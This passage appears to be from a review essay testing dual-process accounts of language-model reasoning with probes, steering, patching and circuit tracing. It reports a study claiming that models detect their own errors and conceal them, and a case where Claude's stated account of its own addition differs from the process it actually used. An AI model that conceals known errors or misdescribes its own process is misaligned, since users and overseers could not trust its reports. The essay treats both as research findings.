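The researchers then used the probe to trigger corrections. On 65 problems with Qwen2.5-3B, asking the model to recheck its work changed no outcomes, although the paper's abstract reports that it did about as much harm as good. Having the model redo the previous step corrected 21 wrong answers but made 16 correct ones wrong. Generating four alternatives for the current step and keeping the one with the lowest error score corrected four answers and made one wrong. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same method corrected four and made none wrong.

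Redoing the previous step reduced the share of these problems in which the probe detected an error from 96–100% to 32–39%. Goel and colleagues infer that the detected error wasn't necessarily what had made the final answers wrong. Their accuracy figures support this, because the models couldn't solve most of the original problems, and even a perfect correction would only have returned them to those problems.

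In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters write out solutions to mathematics problems, and trained a probe to predict from the last hidden state whether the final answer was wrong. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on new problems for Qwen2.5-3B, and between 0.72 and 0.85 for four other models. The models' stated confidence was nearly the same for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) as for correct ones (4.87). A probe on the first step of the solution reached an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier that used only the words of that step reached 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors and conceal them.

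The probe might instead detect that a problem is hard, which a model could represent before it has made any error. To check, the researchers compared correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. In four models the wrong solutions had higher error scores on average, but one of the differences was very small, and each comparison used only 13 to 24 problems. In a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the correct solutions scored higher, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

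They then tried to use the signal to improve the answers. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, at least one was correct 88% of the time. Selecting the solution with the lowest error score gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random solution and 75% for the most common answer. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method was slightly less accurate than choosing at random. Having the models try again lowered accuracy by three points, while having them retry only the answers that were actually wrong raised accuracy by one point.

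Editing the hidden states didn't work much better. Subtracting the probe's error direction while the models wrote changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points. Replacing hidden states with those from a correct solution lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of the two lowered it to zero. The one exception was in the patching experiment, where subtracting the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The percentages suggest the test had only 15 problems, so the gain may have been two answers.

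Yuan and colleagues call the signal "diagnostic, not causal". The evidence that it is diagnostic is stronger than the evidence that it is not causal. Selecting among finished solutions uses the signal only for prediction, so it doesn't test whether the signal affects the model. The poor results of this selection suggest that the probe mostly measures how hard a problem is, which is the same for every solution to that problem. An edit that reduces accuracy to zero disrupts the model too badly to show what the original signal was doing.

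### Whether unused knowledge is a process that lost

Knowledge found in hidden states should count as the output of an analytic process only if it is an answer the model derived from the rule. Most of these probes detect something else. Some detect a fact the rule would need, such as an agent's position in a grid. Others detect a sign of error, which gives no alternative answer. A sign of error is closer to the slower responses De Neys found when people gave heuristic answers to conflict problems. Those slower responses may show that people noticed a conflict, but not that they had worked out the solution.

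Karim and colleagues' probe recovered the correct answer on conflict items. But finding the value of KEY1 is mostly retrieval. Finding the first of several values is closer to applying a rule, and the probe recovered the correct word less often on those questions.

Even a derived answer in the hidden states would fit all three hypotheses. Under hypothesis (a), it is the output of a process that a heuristic overrode. Under (b), it is a cue with too little weight to change the answer, or an intermediate result that contributes to the total. Under (c), the model may hold it for some other purpose, such as explaining the rule, while narrow heuristics determine the choice. Probing is better at ruling out the simpler explanation that the hidden states never contained the information.

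If the readable answer competes with a heuristic, or is one of the cues in a weighted total, the model should choose correctly more often when that answer is more strongly present. Under (c), there should be little or no such relation. Goel and colleagues found no relation, but they measured the presence of an error, and few of their cases could have revealed one. Okcu and colleagues found a modest relation in what the model reported about its surroundings. Adding these reports to a prediction of when a good move would give way to a bad one raised the prediction's score from 0.27 to 0.33, compared with 0.07 for random ranking.

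The same method could be applied to the bandit failure, in which Gemma2 27B wrote infinite scores for the untried buttons and then pressed another one. An experimenter could train a probe on decisions where the model pressed the button with the highest score, then apply it to decisions where it didn't. If the probe still identified the untried buttons as best, the model would have had the right answer available when it chose. But the written scores are in the model's context, so the probe might only be detecting those. To find out whether the right answer was competing for control of the choice, the experimenter would have to strengthen its representation in the hidden states, without changing the record of past rewards, and see whether the model pressed a different button.

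## Changing hidden states and tracing circuits

A probe could read information at the last layer that the model never uses. Because the log-odds are (w − v) · h, only the part of h that lies along w − v affects the choice between walking and driving. If the information about the car lies at right angles to w − v, a probe can read it perfectly even though it has no effect on the choice. To find out whether a model uses some information, an experimenter has to change that information and see whether the answer changes.

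Activation patching does this by copying a hidden state from one run into another, such as from a question about buying a gift card at the car wash into one about washing a car. Steering adds a chosen vector s to the hidden state instead:

new hidden state = h + αs

Here α sets the strength. A common choice for s is the average hidden state for one group of prompts minus the average for another. Adding αs at the last layer changes the log-odds by α(w − v) · s, apart from the final rescaling. If αs is added earlier, it passes through more layers, so the experimenter has to measure its effect. A circuit is a part of the network that can produce most of a behaviour without the rest. In circuit tracing, researchers try to find the whole chain of components that carries information from the question to the answer.

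These experiments can be misleading. Patching a whole hidden state copies everything in it, and in a late layer that may include a nearly finished answer. If a patch has no effect, the information may have been somewhere else, or other components may have compensated. A large edit can also put the model in a state it would never reach by itself, as probably happened when Yuan and colleagues blended two solutions and accuracy fell to zero.

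### How small models do arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good test because everyone agrees on what the analytic process would be. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) looked for that process in four open models that are now old: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The models completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in a single pass, with no written steps. In the main model, Llama 3 8B, every number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the model did not receive the digits separately.

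To find the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of one component at a time with its output from a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far this moved the probabilities from 158 towards 38. Only a few attention components mattered much, and these copied the numbers and the operator to the last position. After that, the important components in the middle and later layers were the steps that transform each vector separately. To check the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of everything outside it with its average. The model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

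Each of those transforming steps contains thousands of neurons, and its output is a sum over them. A neuron with activity a adds a times a fixed vector u to the hidden state. If w is now the stored vector for a possible answer, such as 158, then

neuron's contribution to the score of that answer = a × (u · w)

again apart from rescaling. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for the circuit to work well.

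Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers. One neuron was active for subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180, and its vector raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to a property of one number, such as whether the first was even, and often passed information to later layers without raising the scores of particular answers. The researchers wrote a program to match neurons to such patterns, and it found at least one match for 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

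A neuron that raises the scores of 31 different answers can't solve a subtraction alone, but several neurons' sets of answers can overlap at a single number. In an invented example, some neurons add 3 to the score of every number from 150 to 180, others add 3 to every number from 140 to 160, and others add 3 to every number ending in 8. Then 148, 152 and 168 each score 6, while 158 has the highest score, 9.

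The researchers tested this account by switching neurons off. The model's accuracy was 95% beforehand. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the heuristic, and by less on other problems. The remaining heuristics still supported the right answer, which would explain why accuracy didn't fall further. Removing neurons from several heuristics that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from heuristics that didn't apply. When the model got a problem wrong, it still had plenty of relevant neurons, but their combined support for the correct answer was slightly lower on average.

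Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with an algorithm. The contrast depends partly on how the process is described. A number between 150 and 159 that ends in 8 must be 158, so combining those two facts could count as applying a rule. The researchers acknowledge that they searched for patterns people would recognise, and that models which read numbers digit by digit may work differently. But the circuit they found doesn't use the column method that children learn, and it is too unreliable to be a complete algorithm.

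So a model can do well on a task with exact rules without following the familiar procedure. The circuit consists of many narrow heuristics, as in hypothesis (c), whose contributions add up, as in hypothesis (b). We can't learn much about conflict from it, though, because an ordinary subtraction problem has no tempting wrong answer.

### An addition and its explanation

Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced a similar calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku and compared it with the model's own explanation. The researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's internal steps. Its units, called features, often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as "a number ending in 9". For a given prompt, the researchers graphed how the active features influenced one another and the answer, then tested parts of the graph by changing those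 features in the original model.

For 36 + 59, the graph contained parallel paths. One path estimated the sum at around 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the one, and then adding the tens.

This is an unusually clear case of a stated rule that differs from the process used. In most tests of stated reasons, researchers infer the real process from changes in the answers. Here the column method and the parallel paths both give 95, so the evidence had to come from inside the model. The explanation is also specific enough to check against the graph, and it is wrong because it describes a carrying step that the graph doesn't contain.

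Zhang's explanation for the decimal mistakes fits this case well. The model probably learned two separate skills, describing addition and doing it. Anthropic's researchers suggest much the same.

However, the model wrote its explanation after the answer. If it had written out the column method first, each digit would have become input to the next step, and the explanation might have been accurate. The stated rule also gave the same answer as the process the model used, so the two didn't conflict. The case therefore supports only one part of hypothesis (c), that a model can recite a rule it doesn't use to produce its answer. It doesn't show that this causes knowing-doing gaps.

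The graph describes the imitation network, which doesn't capture everything in the original. The researchers said their graphs gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Directions for validity and plausibility

Belief bias does involve a conflict. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) looked for the source of this bias in hidden states. They tested ten open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,280 syllogisms. Like Poddar and colleagues, they measured bias as the gap in accuracy between items without a conflict and items with one, but they gave valid and invalid arguments equal weight.

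When the models answered immediately, their bias scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.42. Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 0.35, correctly labelled every valid argument with a believable conclusion as valid, but only 61% of those with an unbelievable conclusion. The acceptance rates from the 1983 experiments on people give a score of 0.47 by the same measure, although those experiments used different arguments.

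To find a direction for validity, the researchers averaged the hidden state at the last token before the answer over the arguments that the model labeled valid, then subtracted the average for those it labeled invalid. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, from a separate task in which the model classified single statements as true or false. Adding or subtracting either direction had almost no effect in early layers, but in late layers it reversed nearly all of the model's answers on the task used to find that direction.

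The validity and plausibility directions were also similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was roughly 0.5 to 0.64 in the two models that the paper describes in most detail. Directions from two other tasks, which asked about harmfulness and about whether one category contained another, had cosine similarities of between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity direction.

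Steering with the plausibility direction therefore made models call valid arguments invalid and invalid ones valid, and steering with the validity direction changed their judgements of whether statements were true. In nine of the ten models, steering in at least one layer reversed more than three-quarters of the answers.

Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that models conflate the two concepts. But steering worked in late layers, just before the model had to write "valid" or "invalid" in one task and "true" or "false" in the other. "Valid" and "true" have related meanings and probably similar stored vectors. A vector that favours "true" over "false" might therefore favour "valid" over "invalid" even if the model had represented logic and belief separately until then. The control tasks don't rule this out, because their answers, such as "harmless", are less similar to "valid" than "true" is.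 A better control would be an unrelated question that is also answered "valid" or "invalid", such as whether a parking permit is valid.

Some evidence does connect the overlap with behaviour. Across 57 combinations of models and prompts, an increase of 0.1 in the similarity between the directions corresponded to an increase of about 0.06 in bias. But at the same similarity, immediate answers had a bias 0.19 higher than answers after a chain of thought, and the chain of thought didn't significantly change the similarity. The overlap therefore can't be the whole cause of the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't explained this.

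They also tried to remove the bias by steering: they subtracted the average hidden state for truth judgements from the average for validity judgements, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's hidden states while it judged arguments. In Qwen2.5-32B, the bias fell from 0.35 to 0.07, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. If the researchers calculated both accuracies in the same way, accuracy rose by about 14 points on conflict items and fell by about 13 on the others. If the bias had been masking an intact logical process, removing the bias should have raised accuracy on conflict items without lowering it on the others.

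Qwen3-14B looks like a better example of such a process, because its bias fell from 0.21 to 0.04 and its accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. However, the paper reports the same accuracy, 96.70%, for this model with a chain of thought, so the second figure may be a copying error. The researchers also chose the best layer after seeing the results for every layer, which tends to make an intervention look more effective than it is.

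The results favour a shared representation near the answer, where support for a believable conclusion also counts as support for a valid one. This is close to hypothesis (b), but it would also be compatible with (a) if separate processes for belief and logic worked in earlier layers and produced results in a shared form. Steering in late layers can't distinguish these possibilities, because by then both kinds of information have to affect the same choice of word.

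### Knowing a constraint without using it

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), who also worked on *The Model Says Walk*, used both probes and patching to study hidden constraints like the one in the car-wash question. They argue that models fail such questions because of a "routing problem", in which the constraint is present in the hidden states but doesn't reach the decision.

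Each scenario had four versions. The constraint applied in the first, and the second was rewritten so that it didn't. The third stated the constraint in a sentence, and the fourth instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The researchers set four conditions, which they call knowledge, symmetry, routing and repair, and tested them on two open models. For patching, they copied the last token's hidden state from the version that stated the constraint. They measured the effect as the change in the log-odds of the correct answer over the shortcut answer, in nats (natural-log units).

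| Condition | Measurement | Required | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Probe's accuracy in telling whether the constraint applies | Above 80% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Symmetry | Difference in accuracy between the two versions | At most 5 points | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Routing | Correlation between the probe's reading and the preference for the correct answer | Above 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
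| Repair | Effect of patching when the constraint applies | Above +1 nat | +6.38 | −0.07 |
| Repair | Effect of patching when it doesn't | Within 1 nat of zero | −0.84 | +0.03 |

The paper defines a routing problem as one where a model meets every condition except routing. Qwen3-14B fits that definition. GPT-OSS-20B doesn't, because patching failed to repair it (and moved its preference slightly in the wrong direction), yet the paper calls it the "textbook" case.

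The first problem is that the probe may not show that the models know the constraint. The questions come from HOB, where the two versions of a scenario usually differ in more than the constraint. The researchers call their selection of 100 scenarios CORE100, but it isn't the later CORE-100, whose closely matched pairs were checked by human raters. They tested the probe on scenarios it hadn't seen, so it can't simply have memorised them, but it could have learned that rewritten questions tend to be longer or to contain certain kinds of phrase. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's accuracy was 87.5% by layer 4, close to its peak. Four layers seem very few for working out what a car wash requires, but they could be plenty for detecting differences in wording. A classifier trained on the words alone would show how much of this accuracy is possible without knowing the constraint.

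The routing measure is also hard to interpret, because a low correlation could be a sign of success. The correct answer is to drive when the constraint applies and to walk when it doesn't, so a model that used the constraint perfectly would prefer the correct answer in both versions. Its preference might then be unrelated to whether the probe detected the constraint. A low correlation would be a sign of failure if the researchers compared only the strength of the probe's reading, or only questions where the constraint applied, but they don't specify whether they did.

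The patching results are better evidence because they come from changing the model's hidden state. In Qwen3-14B, patching raised the log-odds of the correct answer from 1.40 to 7.78, or from odds of about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1, so something in the copied state evidently had a large effect. But the model already preferred the correct answer on average before the patch, and the paper doesn't report how many wrong answers the patch corrected. The copied state also came from a prompt that stated the constraint explicitly, so by layer 27 of 40 it may have contained a strong preference for driving as well as the constraint. In that case, the patch would have transferred a decision without showing how the model reached it.

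A transferred decision should have had a similar effect on the questions without the constraint, pushing the model towards the wrong answer, but the effect there was small (−0.84). Later layers may have compared the copied information with the rest of the question and not used it because it didn't apply. That selectivity would be impressive, and it deserves a closer test. The paper mentions a control with shuffled donors and tests at other layers and positions, but gives no results from them.

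For GPT-OSS-20B, the patch may have been in the wrong place. The model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the researchers measured its preference at the end of the prompt. That preference was weak even before patching (0.49 when the constraint applied and 0.05 when it didn't), as one would expect if the model hadn't begun to choose. The researchers also patched only at layer 20 of 24, although the probe had been equally accurate at layer 7.

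The model's behaviour also shows that it can use the constraint. Stating the constraint raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 77% to 94%, whereas adding an irrelevant sentence lowered it to 69%. In the distance sweeps by Li and colleagues, the need for the car seemed to make the same model less inclined to choose walking. The patch shows that one hidden state at the end of the prompt had little effect on the measured preference, but it does not show that the model ignores the constraint.

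### Thinking budgets and the grader

Li, Krishnan and Padman also measured the behaviour of 14 models. Seven tended to apply the constraint when it was absent, while GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B tended to miss it when it was present. They attribute the first tendency to a bias towards the cautious answer rather than to a failure of routing. But they examined the internals of only two models, and neither was among those seven. Qwen3-14B made the two kinds of mistake about equally often.

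The tendencies may also depend on the questions and the grading. GPT-OSS-120B was right 69% of the time when the constraint applied and 87% when it didn't, which made it the clearest case of a model missing constraints. On the later CORE-100, it did better when the constraint applied (87%) than when it didn't (76%).

In another experiment, the researchers gave four models thinking budgets of 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 tokens. The table compares the results with the same models' accuracy in the main experiment.

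| Model | Constraint applies: main experiment | Constraint applies: four budgets | Constraint removed: main experiment | Constraint removed: four budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 87–89% | 60% | −2–4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 78–81% | 79% | 17–22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 83–87% | 78% | 19–22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 83–86% | 76% | 17–20% |

The size of the budget made little difference, partly because different budgets often resulted in the same setting. DeepSeek-R1 has no budget setting, so all four of its conditions were the same. Claude's minimum was 1,024 tokens, so its first two conditions were too. GPT-5.4 had only three levels of effort for the four budgets.

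The researchers interpret the much larger difference from the main experiment as an effect of thinking, which they say makes models apply constraints everywhere. DeepSeek-R1 is a strong reason to doubt this. It always writes a chain of thought, and the requested budget had no effect on it, so it should have done about equally well in both experiments. Instead, its accuracy without the constraint fell from 76% to below 21%. Something else must have changed, and it could have affected the other three models too. (Claude's −2% is an impossible accuracy, so the table contains at least one error.)

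Grading is a plausible cause of the near-zero scores on the rewritten questions and the almost unchanged scores on the originals. A language model graded the answers, and a grader that has been told the original constraint can mark nearly every correct answer to the rewritten question as wrong. This happened in a later test with GPT-5.4.

The same problem may affect the paper's tests of prompts. Telling GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B to think step by step lowered their accuracy on the rewritten questions by 40 to 64 points. On the later test, CORE-100, a simple program read each answer, and a similar instruction changed the four models' selectivity by no more than about 0.01. CORE-100 also had better-matched questions and a different answer format, so grading may not explain the whole difference. Still, the large drop is poor evidence that reasoning makes models apply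 constraints that aren't there.

The paper uses the models' responses to explain the drop. With the added instructions, 84% to 96% of responses mentioned the constraint, whether or not it applied. However, the researchers counted a mention whenever a response shared two content words with their description of the constraint. Advice to drive the car to the car wash would probably count, even if the model never considered why the car had to be there.

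The "routing problem" therefore remains a hypothesis, and it overlaps with hypothesis (b). If a model gives a constraint too little weight in a total, the constraint is also present in the hidden states but doesn't affect the answer enough. To support a more specific claim, researchers would have to find the route that carries the constraint to the answer when the model succeeds and show that this route is inactive when it fails.

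### Representations that a model can put into words

Another approach is to look for a general division within the network rather than start from one task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, proposes a division between information that a model could put into words and a much larger amount of automatic processing. The paper compares this to global workspace theory in neuroscience, in which many specialised processes work separately and some of their results enter a shared space that other processes can use.

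The researchers find the verbalizable part with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For a given layer, they measure how a small change to a hidden state would change the final hidden states at that position and later ones. They average this over many positions in a thousand texts, which gives a matrix J. To read a hidden state h, they calculate

scores for all words = W · (Jh)

where W contains the model's stored vectors, and Jh is first rescaled in the usual way. The highest-scoring words are those that the hidden state tends to make the model write, either now or later. The averaging matters because it separates a general readiness to mention something from the particular words that come next. Multiplying by J also corrects for changes in the hidden states between layers, which a logit lens ignores.

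In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It only counted, but words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts" scored highly in its hidden states. In other examples, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or identified search results as an attempt to manipulate it before it wrote anything about them.

The researchers then suppressed this part of the hidden states. The model could still write fluently, understand its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning when it had to work without writing out the steps. Silent multi-step reasoning therefore seems to depend on the verbalizable part, while much language processing happens outside it. The division also varies with depth. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens gives mostly noise, and in the last few layers it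 mainly shows the next word.

This is closer to Evans and Stanovich's distinction than a comparison of immediate and reasoned answers is. They define analytic processes by their need for working memory, and the verbalizable part resembles working memory in some ways. It holds only a few concepts at a time, many other components can read them, and the model can keep a concept there on instruction while it does something else. So a model may do something like analytic thinking within a single pass, before it writes any reasoning, which Hagendorff and colleagues had assumed was impossible.

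The suppression experiment also comes close to a test that hypothesis (a) calls for, weakening one process while leaving another intact. But complex reasoning may just be easier to disrupt. Evans and Stanovich faced the same objection about time pressure, and their answer suggests a better test, suppressing the verbalizable part while a model answers conflict items. If the model then gave the tempting answer more often, and not just more wrong answers of every kind, the case for a separate heuristic process would be much stronger.

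Even then, the two kinds of processing could divide the work without conflicting. The verbalizable part could hold the intermediate results of a single decision process, while automatic processing supplies the cues. The researchers don't claim that language models have the separate, competing processors that the theory describes in brains. They also regard their lens as incomplete, partly because it identifies only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

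Another of their experiments concerns whether stating a rule is connected with following it. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They never trained it to act on those principles, but its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" had become prominent in its hidden states, and removing their representations largely reversed the improvement.

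So for these principles, what the model was prepared to say affected what it did. This counts against a general version of hypothesis (c), in which stating rules and making choices always depend on separate processes, and against Zhang's similar claim about explaining and doing. The addition case shows that the processes can still be separate for a particular skill. The training may also have created the connection between the principles and the behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often a model's stated rules guide its choices without such training.

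## What these results can and cannot show about cognitive processes

Anthropic's experiment linked what one model was prepared to say to what it did, but either one process or two could produce that link. Different mechanisms can produce the same answers, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a single process adds up cues, as in hypothesis (b), and that on a conflict item

log-odds of the heuristic answer = c − r

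where c is the weight of the cue and r is the weight of the rule. If c is 3 and r is 2, the log-odds are 1, and the program gives the heuristic answer 73% of the time. Now suppose an experimenter asks about the rule with no tempting cue in the question. Only r counts, so the log-odds of the right answer are 2, and the program is right 88% of the time. It seems to know the rule and usually acts against it. That is a knowing-doing gap, and it came from one subtraction.

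Two competing processes can produce exactly the same figures. Suppose a heuristic process supports one answer with strength c, an analytic process supports the other with strength r, each strength varies randomly from one occasion to the next, and the stronger one wins. If the variation follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve that economists often use in models of choice), the heuristic answer wins with probability

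e^c / (e^c + e^r)

which is again 73%. The two accounts agree for every value of c and r. Weakening the heuristic process in one account also has the same effect on the answers as lowering the cue's weight in the other.

### Dissociations and what they prove

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. They usually look for a dissociation, which is a case where a change affects only one of two tasks, or affects one much more than the other. *How types of premises modulate the typicality effect in category-based induction* describes an example from research on reasoning. People's answers depended more on how similar the premises were to the conclusion when they judged whether an argument was strong, and more on logic when they judged whether the same argument was valid. Some researchers take this as evidence for two processes.

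The inference is weak because the same change in the underlying process can change accuracy by different amounts. Suppose tiredness lowers the log-odds of a right answer by 1 on every task. On an easy task, where the log-odds fall from 6 to 5, accuracy drops from 99.8% to 99.3%, which few experiments would detect. On a hard task, where they fall from 1 to 0, accuracy drops from 73% to 50%. Tiredness then seems to impair only the hard task, although it lowered the log-odds equally on both.

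*Memory, reasoning, and categorization* describes a similar dispute about memory. People can report that they remember seeing an item, including details, or that they only know they have seen it. The first report rests on recollection and the second on a feeling of familiarity, according to the two-process account. On the one-process account, both depend on the strength of a single memory signal, and people require a stronger signal before they say "remember". A language model's grasp of a rule could likewise be strong enough for it to recite the rule but too weak to change its choice.

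A double dissociation, in which one change affects only the first task and a different change affects only the second, is harder to explain with a single process. But Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pointed out that a single process can produce one too. For example, let x be the strength of one process, and let the log-odds of success be x + 4 on an easy task and x − 4 on a hard one. Raising x from −6 to −2 raises accuracy on the easy task from 12% to 88% but leaves the hard task below 1%. Raising x from 2 to 6 raises accuracy on the hard task from 12% to 88%, while the easy task stays above 99%. If two different treatments caused these two changes, an experimenter would report a double dissociation.

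State-trace analysis needs weaker assumptions. The experimenter plots accuracy on one task against accuracy on the other, with one point for each condition. If a single underlying quantity drives both tasks, and more of it never lowers either score, all the points must lie on one rising curve. According to *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments*, if several processes were involved, some points would very likely fall off that curve. The clearest sign of this is what Dunn and Kirsner call a reversed association, in which the two scores rise together in one comparison and move in opposite directions in another. The easy and hard tasks above would never produce this pattern. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* reports that many dissociations once used to argue for multiple processes disappear under this analysis.

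None of the experiments on language models described so far used state-trace analysis, but a design used with people would transfer easily. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* compares judgements of whether a conclusion follows with judgements of whether it is believable. The single-process alternative is that people base both judgements on how strong the argument seems.

Even a clear reversed association wouldn't decide between hypotheses (a) and (b), because it is evidence against a single underlying quantity, and (b) already has two. The program produces a reversed association with a single subtraction. With c at 3 and r at 2, it answers 88% of rule questions and 27% of conflict items correctly. Raising r to 3 improves both scores, to 95% and 50%. Raising c to 5 as well leaves the rule score at 95% but lowers the conflict score to 12%, so compared with the starting settings, the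 rule score is higher and the conflict score is lower.

The analysis also assumes that more of a process never lowers accuracy, which may be false, since a language model's accuracy sometimes falls when it reasons for longer. Points that stay on one curve don't prove that there is only one process either, because the experiment may not have varied two processes independently.

### Two strategies in one network

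Answers are more informative when the candidate processes predict opposite results. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, found such a case in questions about order. Someone who hears that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe can work out that Leo is taller than Zoe by following the statements one at a time. Each step is another chance to go wrong, so accuracy should fall as the two people get further apart in the order. For familiar things, such as windmills and toasters, people can just compare two remembered sizes. Sizes are easier to tell apart when they differ a lot, so accuracy should rise with distance in the order.

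In the same 40 people, accuracy rose with distance for an order they had learned and fell with distance for new orders they had to work out from clues. Fifteen of 18 open language models also showed both patterns, with accuracy rising with distance for facts such as the populations of countries and falling for invented statements about people's heights.

To create a conflict, the researchers then gave the models statements that reversed a real order and told them to use only those statements. In 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject, immediate answers were more accurate when the statements matched the real order than when they reversed it. Accuracy on the reversed statements was higher with written reasoning in 98 of the 110 combinations.

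To test whether the two strategies used different parts of the network, Russin and colleagues first trained small transformers from scratch. They erased the direction in the hidden states that encoded an item's place in the familiar order. The networks got worse at questions about familiar items and stopped favouring the familiar order when the statements reversed it, but their accuracy after written reasoning stayed largely intact. Switching off two attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens, sharply reduced accuracy after written reasoning but didn't change answers from memory. Qwen3-32B showed the same basic pattern when the researchers erased its direction for the populations of US states or switched off 32 of its 4,096 heads.

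Half of this double dissociation is unsurprising, because the memory questions came without useful statements, so heads that read statements had little to do. The other half is more impressive, because erasing the familiar order left the models able to reason about the same items. The small networks had learned to reason from step-by-step solutions that the researchers supplied, and the test of a full language model covers only one model and one subject. Still, hypothesis (a) requires that an experimenter can weaken either process without the other, and this experiment comes closer to showing that than any other described so far. It doesn't show that each route produces its own answer before the two are combined, because memory and the statements could also enter a single weighted total by separate routes.

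Evidence from human brains is not decisive either. Russin and colleagues cite a study in which patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex couldn't put names in order from scrambled statements. In another study, a drug that impairs explicit memory improved people's later performance on new pairs of learned items, but each group had only 11 people. *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory and two types of feedback* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of brain activity that left the distinction between the two kinds of thinking ambiguous, and suggests that they may share circuitry.

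### Competence and performance

A model might also answer a conflict item wrongly because it has the right process but fails to use it. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, such as a speaker's knowledge of grammar, from performance, what the speaker says on a given occasion. Tired speakers make grammatical mistakes without having forgotten the rules.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine a common argument against crediting language models with mental capacities. A model with a given capacity would succeed on every task for which that capacity is enough, so a model that fails one of these tasks probably lacks the capacity. The argument works well for a student who excels on one tutor's arithmetic tests but does no better than chance on everyone else's, and who probably can't do arithmetic. But a single failure can have other causes. Programs often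 split "strawberry" into tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so a model that miscounts the r's may never have received the letters one by one. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem with perception. They also cite Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024), whose list of causes includes extra demands made by the task, limits on computation and interference between mechanisms.

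People fail in predictable ways too. After studying words like "bed", "rest" and "tired", many people confidently report having seen "sleep", which wasn't on the list. This shows that association affects memory, but it doesn't show that people lack other ways of thinking.

The opposite error is to blame every failure on interference, because then no wrong answer could count against the capacity. Researchers can test this explanation by removing the supposed obstacle and checking whether the model then answers correctly. Li and colleagues did this by stating the hidden constraint, and most of Llama 4 Scout's mistakes disappeared. Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines are also fair only if both work under similar limits. For example, an experimenter who makes a model answer in one word shouldn't compare it with people who had pen and paper.

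Grzankowski and colleagues recommend attributing undemanding mental states, such as knowledge and beliefs, to a language model on the same kind of evidence we accept for people, unless there is a particular reason not to. They are more cautious about consciousness. Their recommendation seems a sensible default for judging whether a model knows a rule, but it doesn't help much in identifying the process behind a choice, because hypotheses (a) and (b) both allow that the model knows the rule.

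### One network running for a short or long time

The two kinds of thinking may differ only in how long a single network runs. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* proposes this for people, modelling them as if their brains contained a language model that continues patterns. It credits the idea to William Cunningham and Philip Zelazo, who argued in 2007 that the same network produces both "implicit" and "explicit" judgements, with the explicit ones taking more time and reflection. In the bat-and-ball problem, "10 cents" is a likely immediate continuation, while the right answer comes at the end of a longer continuation that first sets up two equations.

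This account can explain much of the evidence for two systems. Rehearsing digits makes people less analytic because the digits keep interrupting the longer sequence. People sense a conflict when several incompatible continuations are likely at once, and deliberation is a learned habit for choosing one. By this definition, even the two-weight program, which has only one process, is in conflict, because its 73–27 split between two answers has 0.84 bits of uncertainty out of a maximum of 1.

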